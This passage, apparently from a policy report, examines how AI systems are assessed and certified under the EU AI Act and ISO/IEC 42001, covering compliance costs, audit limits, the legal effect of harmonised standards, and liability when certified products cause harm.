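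The temporary power to assess AI under an existing designation should relieve some of this pressure, but it helps only bodies whose earlier designation covered competence in AI. An authority that designated a body to assess hip implants may never have checked for that competence.

### What does compliance cost?

The most widely used cost estimates come from the Commission's 2021 proposal. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. It also estimated that users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where appropriate.

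These figures do not include setting up a quality management system. A study for the Commission estimated that this costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for maintenance. A company with ten high-risk products could spread the initial cost across them, at €19,300 to €33,000 each. A start-up with one product would have to spend more on the quality system than the average high-risk AI system is worth. A medical device maker would only have to extend its existing quality system.

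All these estimates predate the final Act and its standards, so they are better for comparing types of company than for budgeting. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected, but gave no new figure in the recitals. They allowed all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies to meet parts of the quality system requirement in a simplified way. They also extended the simplified form for technical documentation to somewhat larger firms.

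### Is self-assessment enough?

Lawmakers explained in a recital to the original Act why they relied on providers. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but the risks of systems such as hiring tools were different, so it seemed appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". There is also a practical argument for the limit. If notified bodies struggle to assess medical devices and biometrics in time, adding every hiring tool and credit score would lengthen the queue, and a certifier without expertise in discrimination might add little beyond a fee and formal approval.

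Providers that assess their own systems are still regulated. They must sign a declaration, keep it for ten years and show their evidence to authorities on request. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

For small companies, however, the cap is whichever amount is lower. A maker of hiring tools with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum fine of €60,000. If a careful assessment costs €10,000 and an authority catches one in twenty makers that skip it, the average fine for skipping is at most €3,000. The authority would have to catch at least one in six before the average fine matched the cost of the assessment. A maker may also fear losing customers or having to withdraw its product, but someone has to discover the problem first. The July amendment extended the lower cap to the next larger class of companies.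 For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million.

The case for letting providers assess their own systems is weakest on detecting bad tools, because rejected applicants are unlikely to notice them and six member states had no designated authority in June 2026. Providers also set many of their own limits, as the developers of the art installation did with much less at stake.

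A notified body, as an independent assessor, could find missing test reports, groups too small to support the claimed accuracy, and training data with hardly any Polish CVs. These problems are fairly common, and a company under pressure to launch is likely to overlook them. A notified body would not solve every problem, since it too may have to accept a generous limit that the maker has justified.

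The lack of capacity is a good reason to delay outside assessment, but not to rule it out permanently. Article 43 lets the Commission extend Annex VII, or parts of it, to any of the other uses in Annex III without a new law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough resources. The evidence needed to judge internal control does not exist yet. Market surveillance authorities could produce some by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of perhaps fifty self-assessed hiring tools. If the experts reached the same conclusions as the makers, there would be little reason to pay for a notified body every time.

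### Should medical devices leave the Act's direct scope?

Medical device makers, which already need a notified body, object to now having to satisfy two laws. Many wanted their products moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where little of the AI Act applies directly and the product law incorporates its requirements instead. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, which Morgan Lewis called unfortunate. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* also mentions efforts to keep devices from falling under several frameworks at once.

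The strongest argument for moving medical devices out of Section A is administrative. Device law already requires clinical evidence, a quality system and monitoring after sale, and its notified bodies know the products. Keeping devices in Section A may force these bodies to obtain a second designation, as Team-NB pointed out, when they have little spare capacity. It could also produce two sets of guidance that interpret similar duties differently.

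The case for keeping them rests on risks that device law might miss. In the recitals to the amendment, the European Parliament and Council listed bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks specific to AI, and argued that the Act complements product law without duplicating it. A clinical study of the skin cancer software might show good accuracy overall while including very few patients with dark skin. A competent device assessor could notice this, but the AI Act sets a separate requirement for the quality of training data and gives the notified body access to that data.

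According to Team-NB, the decision does not affect the requirements developers must meet or the form of the assessment. If medical devices had moved, lawmakers would have written the AI requirements into device law. So the disagreement is largely about who designates the assessors, which authorities interpret the rules and how soon the rules apply. The requirements already exist for medical devices, but the Commission must now draft them for machinery and have them in force by August 2028, and any delay would leave a gap.

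As a compromise, the amendment requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The matching duty under the AI Act can then stop applying to those products. The Commission must also publish, by 1 August 2027, guidance on combining the two sets of rules. If it does this well, device makers will avoid most of the duplication, and the checks on data and bias will still protect patients. But the makers will have only a year to adapt before the requirements apply, and will need their notified bodies' attention during that year.

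## What does a voluntary AI certificate prove?

The law lets the maker of the hiring tool assess its own product, but the supermarket can still demand an outside check as a condition of the contract. The maker is most likely to offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders and describes the standard as "AI's first global trust mark".

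The certificate is good evidence that a company has procedures for managing its AI and that auditors found staff following them, but weak evidence that any particular AI system works well.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The maker of the hiring tool must decide which parts of its business the management system covers, and its top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The maker must then assess risks and impacts, train its staff, keep records, carry out its plans, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks these clauses into 159 audit questions.

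Annex A adds 38 controls, which are specific measures on matters such as data, suppliers and information for users. A company doesn't have to adopt them all. It writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it applies and the ones it leaves out, with reasons. A company that only uses other people's AI might leave out controls on developing AI systems. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), a study by a consultancy that sells checks on such claims, warns buyers that a certificate doesn't show which controls the holder has excluded.

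A buyer has to read a certificate's scope carefully. The certificate that LL-C (2026), a certification body, issued to the Danish company Auditdata covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products", and in consulting and internal processes. This wording fits programmers who use an AI assistant at least as well as it fits AI inside the products, which a customer might assume is included. Only the statement of applicability (version 02, dated 12 March 2026) could help settle what is covered. The certificate also states that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

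### The two-stage audit and the years after it

ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, requires that sentence. The standard supplements the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces much of both standards in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form that certifiers fill in when they apply for accreditation.

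In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors read the company's documents, including its risk assessment and AI policy, and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and go through records to check, among other things, whether the company follows its own policies and procedures.

As in product certification, someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate. If the auditors found a major nonconformity, the company must first correct it and the certification body must verify the correction. For a minor one, the company needs only an acceptable plan to correct it, so it can receive the certificate before it has fixed known minor faults.

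The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit, which may cover only part of the management system. In the third year, they audit the whole system for recertification. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Between audits, the maker must report changes that could affect the management system, such as a new owner or a major change to its processes. It may not have to report a new version of the hiring tool if that version went through the usual release procedure.

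Auditors work from samples and must tell the client so. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, and staff have been skipping the required tests on three of them. An auditor who picks five systems at random has about a 66% chance of missing all three. A good auditor starts with the riskiest systems, which improves the odds of catching the problem if the company has rated its risks honestly.

The client may also withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certification body asks about this before the audit, and can proceed without the material if it concludes that it can still audit the management system adequately. This is often reasonable for a check on procedures, but it would not be for a test of the tool itself.

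### How a certified company can sell a bad tool

Suppose the maker's procedure requires a test of every release in each language that applicants use, and lets the head of product accept a miss rate of up to 10%. In the latest test, the tool missed 8% of the food hygiene certificates listed in Polish CVs. Staff recorded the result, the head of product signed it and the maker shipped the release.

The auditor finds the test, the limit and the signature in order. But in the town where half the applicants write in Polish, the tool misses the certificate of about one in twelve Polish-speaking applicants who have it. The auditor could object if the maker had never considered the effect on applicants, or had called such errors unacceptable in its own risk assessment. Otherwise, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error rate against which the auditor could judge the 10% limit, and neither does EN 18286, the European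 quality management standard.

The maker could miss its own limit and still keep its certificate. If the tool had overlooked 15%, but staff had noticed, opened a case and set a date for the repair, the auditor might well count their response as evidence that the management system works, even though applicants would keep losing jobs until the repair was made.

Surve and colleagues tried to measure how much practices that pass an audit can differ in quality. They invented an operator of self-driving vehicles, wrote an audit record for it, and rated each practice on criteria such as how well staff monitored and improved it. In this record, 89.9% of the entries conformed to ISO/IEC 42001, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached the researchers' "High assurance" category. Under other definitions of the category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the company is fictional, these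 figures show that conforming practices can vary widely in quality, but not how common weak practices are among real certificate holders.

The researchers also applied their method to a real accident. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. Investigators found faults in the car's perception and control, and in how the company communicated and reported the incident. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001, which did not exist yet, could plausibly have uncovered the weak reporting, but finding the dangerous manoeuvre would have required testing the car.

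### Who checks the certifiers?

When ISO/IEC 42006 came out, BSI (2025), the British standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors and said that AI developers provide many of the assurance services sold in the UK. BSI sells certification, so it gains from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but its concern is reasonable. According to Tesseract Academy, companies could buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for about 19 months before ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, existed. In the meantime, accreditation bodies had general rules, and Canada's accreditation body used a draft of the new standard.

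ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have a university-level education or the equivalent, four years of full-time experience in IT or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training, and recent practice in auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know about machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment. One year of AI work is not much preparation for judging whether a company's bias tests make sense, although the certifier can bring in technical experts to advise.

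The standard also contains a method for calculating audit time. The certifier can divide the resulting hours among the team but can't reduce the total, which stops certifiers from competing by offering shorter audits.

The rules on consulting are stricter than the general ones. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It can teach a public course using generic material, and it can point out possible improvements during an audit, provided it doesn't recommend a particular solution. Without this ban, a certifier could sell the maker a testing procedure and later approve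 it. The ban doesn't remove the more ordinary conflict of interest, which is that the maker chooses and pays the certifier.

Accreditation bodies are supposed to keep that conflict in check. At least three of them work with ISO/IEC 42006:

- NABCB in India
- the Standards Council of Canada, whose first accredited certifier was MHM Advisory, as Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reported
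- the British accreditation body, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*

Other accreditation bodies have accredited certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 and probably apply it too. BSI (2026) holds accreditations from the American body ANAB and the Dutch RvA as well as from UKAS. Italy's Accredia has accredited Bureau Veritas (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026), and JASANZ, the body for Australia and New Zealand, has accredited A Good Certification Group. techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026) describes that company as one of only four in the world with "the accreditation". This can be true only if "the accreditation" means accreditation by JASANZ, because Schellman, BSI, MHM Advisory and Bureau Veritas are four other accredited certifiers. UKAS alone had seven certifiers in the first group of its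 pilot and twelve in the second.

The number of certificates is harder to establish. The best source is the ISO Survey, which covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). The survey counts only accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025, so it misses unaccredited ones and everything issued in 2026. Its headline figures concern older standards, such as 1,611,729 certificates for ISO 9001. *Among the Giants* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), an October 2026 press release from Aventra Group of Malaysia, puts the number of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 at "fewer than 400" worldwide. That figure is too weak to serve as a count, because the release gives no source for it and Aventra, which had just received a certificate, had an interest in making it look rare.

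### Certifying a product instead of an organisation

Canada's accreditation body tried both approaches in its pilot. On one track, assessors examined an organisation's management system against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. On the other, they reviewed AI products and services along the lines of ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. Sartoretto reported that ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design, and that in riskier settings a certifier should combine it with a sector scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules. Food safety programmes already work this way.

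A product certifier can accept the maker's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence about the maker's processes, then spend its own time examining the hiring tool. A product certificate is much less useful for assessing those processes, because one good product is weak evidence of how the company will handle the next.

Two publicly documented schemes go further towards assessing the system itself. AI Verify comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that links its standard to insurance.

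| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Verify | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the criteria | ISO and IEC | A government agency and the foundation it set up | A private company |
| Who assesses | A certification body | The company itself, or a tester it hires | An auditor that the owner has approved |
| What they examine | The organisation's management of AI | One AI system and the processes around it | An AI agent and the controls around it |
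| What outsiders can see | The certificate's scope and status, on request | The criteria and software, plus the report if the company releases it | The criteria, plus the report if the company shares it |

AI Verify combines a checklist of processes with software that measures fairness, robustness and explainability. For the hiring tool, it could calculate how often men and women reach the shortlist and show which parts of a CV influence the ranking. It has no pass mark and produces a report, so it isn't certification in the ISO sense. The supermarket would get figures it could question, but it would have to decide whether they were good enough.

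Singapore followed this in 2025 with an assurance pilot that paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI. The published report is more useful as a guide to testing than as a verdict on the 17 applications. It found, among other things, that suitable test data seldom existed at the start and that testers often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answers.

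AIUC-1 offers a certificate for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Auditors review the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or produce harmful output. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests suit software that changes monthly much better than an annual check of procedures. The approved auditors include Schellman, which also certifies to ISO/IEC 42001, but for AIUC-1 the standard's owner approves the auditors, and no national accreditation body has to agree.

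Insurance could create a financial reason to test AI systems strictly. An ordinary certifier collects its fee even if the product later fails, while an insurer that relies on a careless test has to pay the claims. This works only if whoever sets the standard also bears a real share of the losses.

It also works only for harms that lead to claims. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, costing each of them €2,000. If one in a hundred finds out and claims successfully, the insurer pays €20,000 for harm worth €2 million. An insurer has far more reason to test whether the tool leaks CVs than whether it overlooks Polish certificates, because a leak is likely to be discovered.

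### Are voluntary schemes worth having?

One argument for voluntary certificates is speed. ISO/IEC 42001 was available almost three years before the first standard for the EU's AI Act had legal effect, and the Act's main duties for hiring tools are still a year away. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a company that makes AI video, told CEPA that standards "gave us structure" on managing risk, data security and privacy while AI moved too fast for rigid laws. A company that begins now will also have an inventory of its AI systems and people who know how to handle an audit. Canada's pilot led to changes in the requirements for certifiers and the training of assessors before any client had to depend on the results, which is a good reason to experiment before a law makes mistakes more serious.

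Procurement is probably the stronger motive. If 100 customers each spend three days examining the same maker's AI policy, risk records and complaints procedure, they spend 300 working days on largely identical work. One competent audit could replace most of that work, but the supermarket would still need to ask questions about its own applicants, because an auditor of the maker's procedures will not have asked them.

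Sellers don't always respect this limit. Aventra Group announced that its certificate would let clients "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months. A client that did so would skip checks the certificate was never meant to replace. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to act against misleading claims, if necessary by suspending or withdrawing the certificate. But the certifier would be disciplining its own paying customer, and buyers are better protected if they know what the certificate covers.

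Makers can also shop around for a lenient certifier. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, quoted by Sartoretto, warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited bodies. Costa sells accredited certificates, but the economics support the warning, because buyers who can't tell a strict certifier from a lax one won't pay extra for strictness. Buyers can insist on accreditation, but they may struggle to verify it. Tesseract Academy searched the UKAS register in August 2026 and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, although UKAS tells visitors to its website that they can view the accredited certifiers there. Buyers can't browse the international database of certificates by certifier either, so they need a certificate number to search it.

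Narrow scope is easier to deal with. AWS's 2024 certificate covered four named services, which is acceptable as long as customers don't think it covers the whole company. Tesseract Academy advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the date the certifier was accredited for this particular standard, and the statement of applicability. If a maker refuses to provide the statement, the buyer has to trust the certificate without knowing what the auditors checked.

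The cost of certification is a harder objection to answer. CEPA expects many companies to want both the ISO certificate and the European standard, which large firms can afford but small ones may not be able to. If supermarkets demand certificates from every supplier, a small company with an excellent hiring tool could lose the contract to a big one with a worse tool but a good compliance department. The head of A Good Certification Group, quoted by IT Brief Australia, conceded that businesses have long seen certification as something they "have to get to remain commercially competitive".

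A supermarket could avoid some of this by putting test results first. It could require the maker to show that the tool overlooks no more than 1% of the hygiene certificates in several hundred Polish CVs the maker has never seen, and to repeat the test after every major release. A small maker with a good tool could pass. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would then be a useful extra, because it gives the supermarket some reason to expect that the maker will notice when the results get worse and tell its customers.

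## How much legal certainty does a standard or certificate give?

In December 2026, the maker of a hiring tool can largely know before the first sale what the law requires of its quality management system, because it can follow EN 18286. It can't yet know what the law requires of the tool's accuracy or training data. Neither a standard nor a certificate determines who pays if the tool harms someone.

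### What the presumption of conformity does

The presumption of conformity comes from Article 40 of the AI Act, and it shifts the burden of proof. If a market surveillance authority doubts that a maker controls its training data properly, a maker that used its own method has to explain why that method meets the law, but if the maker followed a cited harmonised standard on data, the authority has to show that the maker still falls short of the law.

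A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal, so a provider that followed EN 18286 between its adoption in July 2026 and its citation in October did not have that presumption. Each citation covers only one edition, so a revised text needs its own citation.

The European Commission's request to the standards bodies tied the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Following a standard on logging therefore does not help the maker in a dispute about discrimination.

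The presumption comes from following the standard, whether or not the maker ever hires a certification body. A maker that stops following the standard loses the presumption even if it still holds a certificate.

An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence, such as complaints that the maker's procedures failed to catch. Even if an authority finds that a system complies, Article 82 allows it to order the provider to deal with a risk the system still poses to health, safety or fundamental rights.

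### How far EN 18286 reaches

The Commission cited EN 18286:2026 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert lists as in force from 14 October. To determine the citation's legal effect, a provider has to read the decision together with Annex ZA of the standard, which matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the Act. A clause without a match creates no presumption of conformity, though it may still be good advice.

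Article 17 lists thirteen things that a provider's quality system must include, and the October 2025 draft from CEN covered most of them under recognisable headings. The draft also had a clause on environmental sustainability, which is not on Article 17's list.

A quality standard can cover a legal duty without settling whether the maker has met it. For example, Article 17 requires the quality system to include the risk management system described in Article 9. An assessor using EN 18286 can confirm that the maker has a risk management system, but whether that system is good enough depends on Article 9, and the standard for that article is still a draft.

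Article 11, on technical documentation, raises a similar problem. The CEN draft has a clause on product documentation. A standard of this kind can specify how the maker should compile, approve and update its file, but it can't supply the contents, such as an acceptable error rate.

The wording of the law also leaves a gap. Article 40, as adopted in 2024, ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15), and the Commission's request likewise refers to Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3. On a literal reading, following EN 18286 therefore creates no presumption for Article 17, the article the standard was mainly written to cover. The Commission evidently takes a different view, since it asked for a standard on Article 17 and then cited the result. A national authority would have little reason to disagree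 with the Commission, but a rejected applicant's lawyer might argue for the literal reading.

The maker gets legal certainty about only a small part of the law. It can find out which procedures it needs and defend them by pointing to a text that the Commission has approved. It has no such text for the questions most likely to end in a dispute, such as how many errors are too many.

The European Commission uses "legal certainty" in a narrower sense than most companies would. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it described its task as ensuring that standards follow the lawful procedure and match the essential requirements. A standard can pass both checks and still leave a provider unsure whether its product meets those requirements, especially if the standard requires the provider to choose its own limits.

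### What to do where no standard is cited

A provider can justify its own solution instead of waiting for the missing standards, but its technical file must then describe that solution in detail.

Article 15, for example, requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The maker of the hiring tool might decide that the tool may overlook at most 1% of food hygiene certificates in Polish CVs. To defend this limit, the maker could record how much harm a wrong rejection does, what competing tools achieve, how it built the test, and what it would cost to halve the error rate. It could also follow the published draft standards, which create no presumption of conformity but are decent evidence of what specialists consider sound practice.

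A maker that takes this route learns whether its justification was good enough only when somebody challenges it, and two authorities could reach different answers about the same tool. A large company can pay lawyers to reduce this risk and can usually survive being wrong. The lack of a cited standard matters more for a start-up with one product.

Under Article 42 of the Act itself, a provider that has trained and tested its system on data reflecting the setting where it is meant to be used is presumed to meet the rule that data must suit that setting. The maker could therefore strengthen its position by including plenty of CVs from towns where applicants write in Polish. The presumption covers only this one rule about data.

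The Commission can also adopt its own *common specifications*. Article 41 allows this if the Commission expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have refused its request, delivered late, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. Following the specifications creates the same presumption as following a harmonised standard. If the Commission later cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

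Common specifications give providers less freedom than standards do. A provider that doesn't follow a harmonised standard only has to show that it meets the law, while one that doesn't follow common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent to them. If a specification set a 1% limit on the miss rate, the maker of the hiring tool would no longer have to guess the limit, but a 3% miss rate would be very hard to defend.

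In February 2026, the Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications for the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the Commission's October proposal on standardisation would clarify how it may use them as a back-up to harmonised standards. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends them only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness. It warns that extending their use before the wider reform could itself create uncertainty. These concerns are fair, although the drafting of harmonised standards has not been very open either. The AI standards also look like an exceptional case, given how late they are.

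An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a legal presumption that its holder complies with the EU AI Act, even if every sentence of the standard matches Article 17. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that the Commission neither requested for the Act nor has ever cited for it. A maker that holds the certificate can reuse its risk records and audit reports as evidence, but an authority does not have to assume that they are enough.

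### When courts treat a standard as law

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice changed the legal position of harmonised standards. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), concerned crushed stone that a Dublin builder had bought from Irish Asphalt for the floors of a youth centre. The stone contained pyrite, which can swell when exposed to air and moisture. The building cracked, and the builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for this kind of stone.

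The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law. Although a private body wrote the standard, it did so at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and the citation gave the standard legal effect. So if a provider and an authority disagree about what a clause in EN 18286 means, a national court can ask the Court of Justice for a binding answer.

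The other half of the ruling gets less attention but matters more to buyers. The Court held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was fit for its purpose under sales law. The presumption exists so that products can move freely within the EU, and it doesn't determine the buyer's rights. By the same reasoning, a supermarket could sue the maker of a hiring tool that isn't fit for its purpose, even if the maker had followed every cited standard.

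In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused because the texts were under copyright. The Court ruled that the public interest in knowing the law required disclosure.

The ruling did not make every standard free to download. It concerned requests to the Commission for documents, and the catalogue that carries the CEN draft still sells EN 18286 as a PDF. However, according to the notes in EESC (2026), Commission official Guillaume Roty said at a hearing in March 2026 that the Court's rulings meant standards should be "public, free, and accessible".

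Together, the rulings give people a better chance of challenging an AI standard. Suppose a women's organisation obtains the future standard on risk management and finds that it lets a provider choose any gap between men's and women's chances, as long as the provider justifies it in writing. The organisation could argue that the standard does not protect fundamental rights as the Act requires, and that the Commission should not have cited it.

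A private party would probably struggle to challenge the Commission's citation of a standard directly in the EU courts. They hear private challenges to a Commission decision only from people it directly affects, and often only if it singles them out. The deadline is only two months, plus a few weeks for formalities, so for EN 18286 it falls around the turn of the year. It is more realistic to go through a national court. A rejected applicant could sue there, and if the other side relied on the standard, the judge could ask the Court of Justice whether the citation is valid. Member states have easier access to the EU courts and can also file a formal objection with the Commission.

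If a challenge succeeded, providers that had relied on the standard would lose the presumption, though the Court can limit the retroactive effect. The rulings reduce legal certainty for providers somewhat to give the public more control. After *James Elliott*, the European Commission issued guidance for officials who check standards and began publishing citations as legislation instead of as notices. It told the Ombudsman that it keeps improving its assessments "to avoid legal challenges". More careful checks make a citation harder to overturn, but they can also delay it. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the open-source organisation OpenForum Europe still lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for reform.

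### The breast implants that had a certificate

The best-known European case of harm after certification involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and audited the factory several times, announcing each visit in advance. PIP showed the auditors its approved medical gel but filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants.

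PIP could no longer pay for the harm it had caused, so many of the women sought compensation from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued it for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. The body had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The Court accepted that the rules on notified bodies existed partly to protect patients, but left each country to decide when a careless body has to pay damages.

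National courts then reached different results:

- Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had reason for suspicion.
- In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients under German tort law. It sent the case back to the lower court.
- In 2021, a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, in a case involving about 2,700 women.

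Insurance cover also depended on where the patient was treated. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not prevent PIP's insurer from limiting its cover to harm that occurred in France. A patient treated in Germany could therefore have no claim on the policy, despite having the same implant, with the same marking, as a patient treated in France.

Certifiers can still be liable after *Schmitt*, but a patient has to find a national rule that allows the claim and then prove what the certifier knew or should have noticed. Lawmakers responded to the breast implant scandal behind the case by tightening the checks, and the EU regulation on medical devices now requires unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years.

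Annex VII of the AI Act has no such requirement. The maker of the stadium's face recognition system could send the notified body results from a good model and then sell a cheaper one that makes more false matches. If courts applied the reasoning in *Schmitt* to the AI Act, the body might not have to check for the switch until it had reason to suspect one. It could check by recording a digital fingerprint of the model it assessed and comparing it with the copy running at the stadium, which is much easier than cutting open an implant.

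### Who pays when certified AI does harm?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 gives injured people a clearer claim against the maker. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. Importers and makers of faulty components can be liable too. The directive does not list notified bodies among the liable parties, so claims against them still depend on national law.

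A certificate is no defence under the EU Product Liability Directive. A manufacturer can escape liability if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but harmonised standards are voluntary, so following one does not normally qualify for this defence. A court may still treat compliance with a standard as evidence that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard with AI. Suppose the skin cancer software finds 95 of 100 cancers in patients with light skin but only 70 of 100 in patients with dark skin. It misses the cancer of a patient with dark skin, who becomes seriously ill. The maker can reply that no software finds every cancer and that the software might have missed this one even without the defect.

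If the software missed 30 of 100 cancers in patients with dark skin, and software that worked equally well for everyone would have missed 5, the fault accounts for the other 25. The chance that the fault harmed a particular patient whose cancer was missed is then 25 in 30, or about 83%. If the software had missed only 9 cancers, the fault would account for 4 of them, or 44%, and the patient could lose the case even though the software was worse for people with dark skin.

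The directive eases the patient's burden of proof. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once the patient has made a plausible case, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The 83% in the first version of the example should be enough. The test reports that the maker wrote for its notified body may become the patient's best evidence.

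A court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act could help patients most here, through its rules on data and accuracy, but those rules apply to AI in medical devices only from August 2028. Until then, patients have to rely on device law. The presumption of defect may also conflict with the presumption of conformity. A maker that has followed a cited standard on data will argue that it met the requirement, and the patient will argue that the presumption of conformity does not bind a court deciding on compensation. *James Elliott* supports the patient by analogy, but it concerned a contract and a different law, so the point is not settled.

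The directive is little help in claims over the hiring tool. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. Losing the chance of a job is none of these, and a recital states that discrimination alone does not trigger liability. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

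If the tool marks a woman down, she would probably sue the supermarket under equality law. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability for sex discrimination does not depend on fault, so the supermarket can't excuse itself by showing that it bought a certified tool in good faith. She still has to find out that something went wrong and produce enough facts to shift the burden of proof to the supermarket.

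If she wins, the supermarket can try to recover the money from the maker. Its chances depend mainly on their contract, but also on whether the maker can pay. The AI Act requires notified bodies, but not providers, to carry liability insurance, so a supermarket buying from a small company has good reason to ask for proof of insurance as well as the certificate.

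## Are AI standards and certificates interoperable across countries?

Suppose a company in Toronto makes the hiring tool, and a Polish supermarket chain wants to buy the tool. It has to exchange data with the chain's personnel software. The company has to find out whether European requirements match the ones it already meets, and it wants people in Poland to accept its Canadian certifier's work. "Interoperability" can refer to any of these, and a company can have one without the others.

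*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the shipping container to show how little countries need to standardise. Containers of a standard size fit ships, trains and lorries everywhere, while each country keeps its own speed limits and rules on what containers may hold. Google's charitable arm funded the report, which comes from CEIMIA, an AI research centre in Montreal.

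Companies have done more than standards bodies to standardize how AI systems exchange data. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives AI systems a common way to connect to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets AI agents from different makers pass tasks to each other. Connecting 10 AI systems to 30 programs would take 300 separate connections without a shared protocol, but with one, developers adapt each of the 40 products once. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted Anthropic's protocol, but Faveri and colleagues worry that competing protocols will force companies to choose between them or build extra software to connect them.

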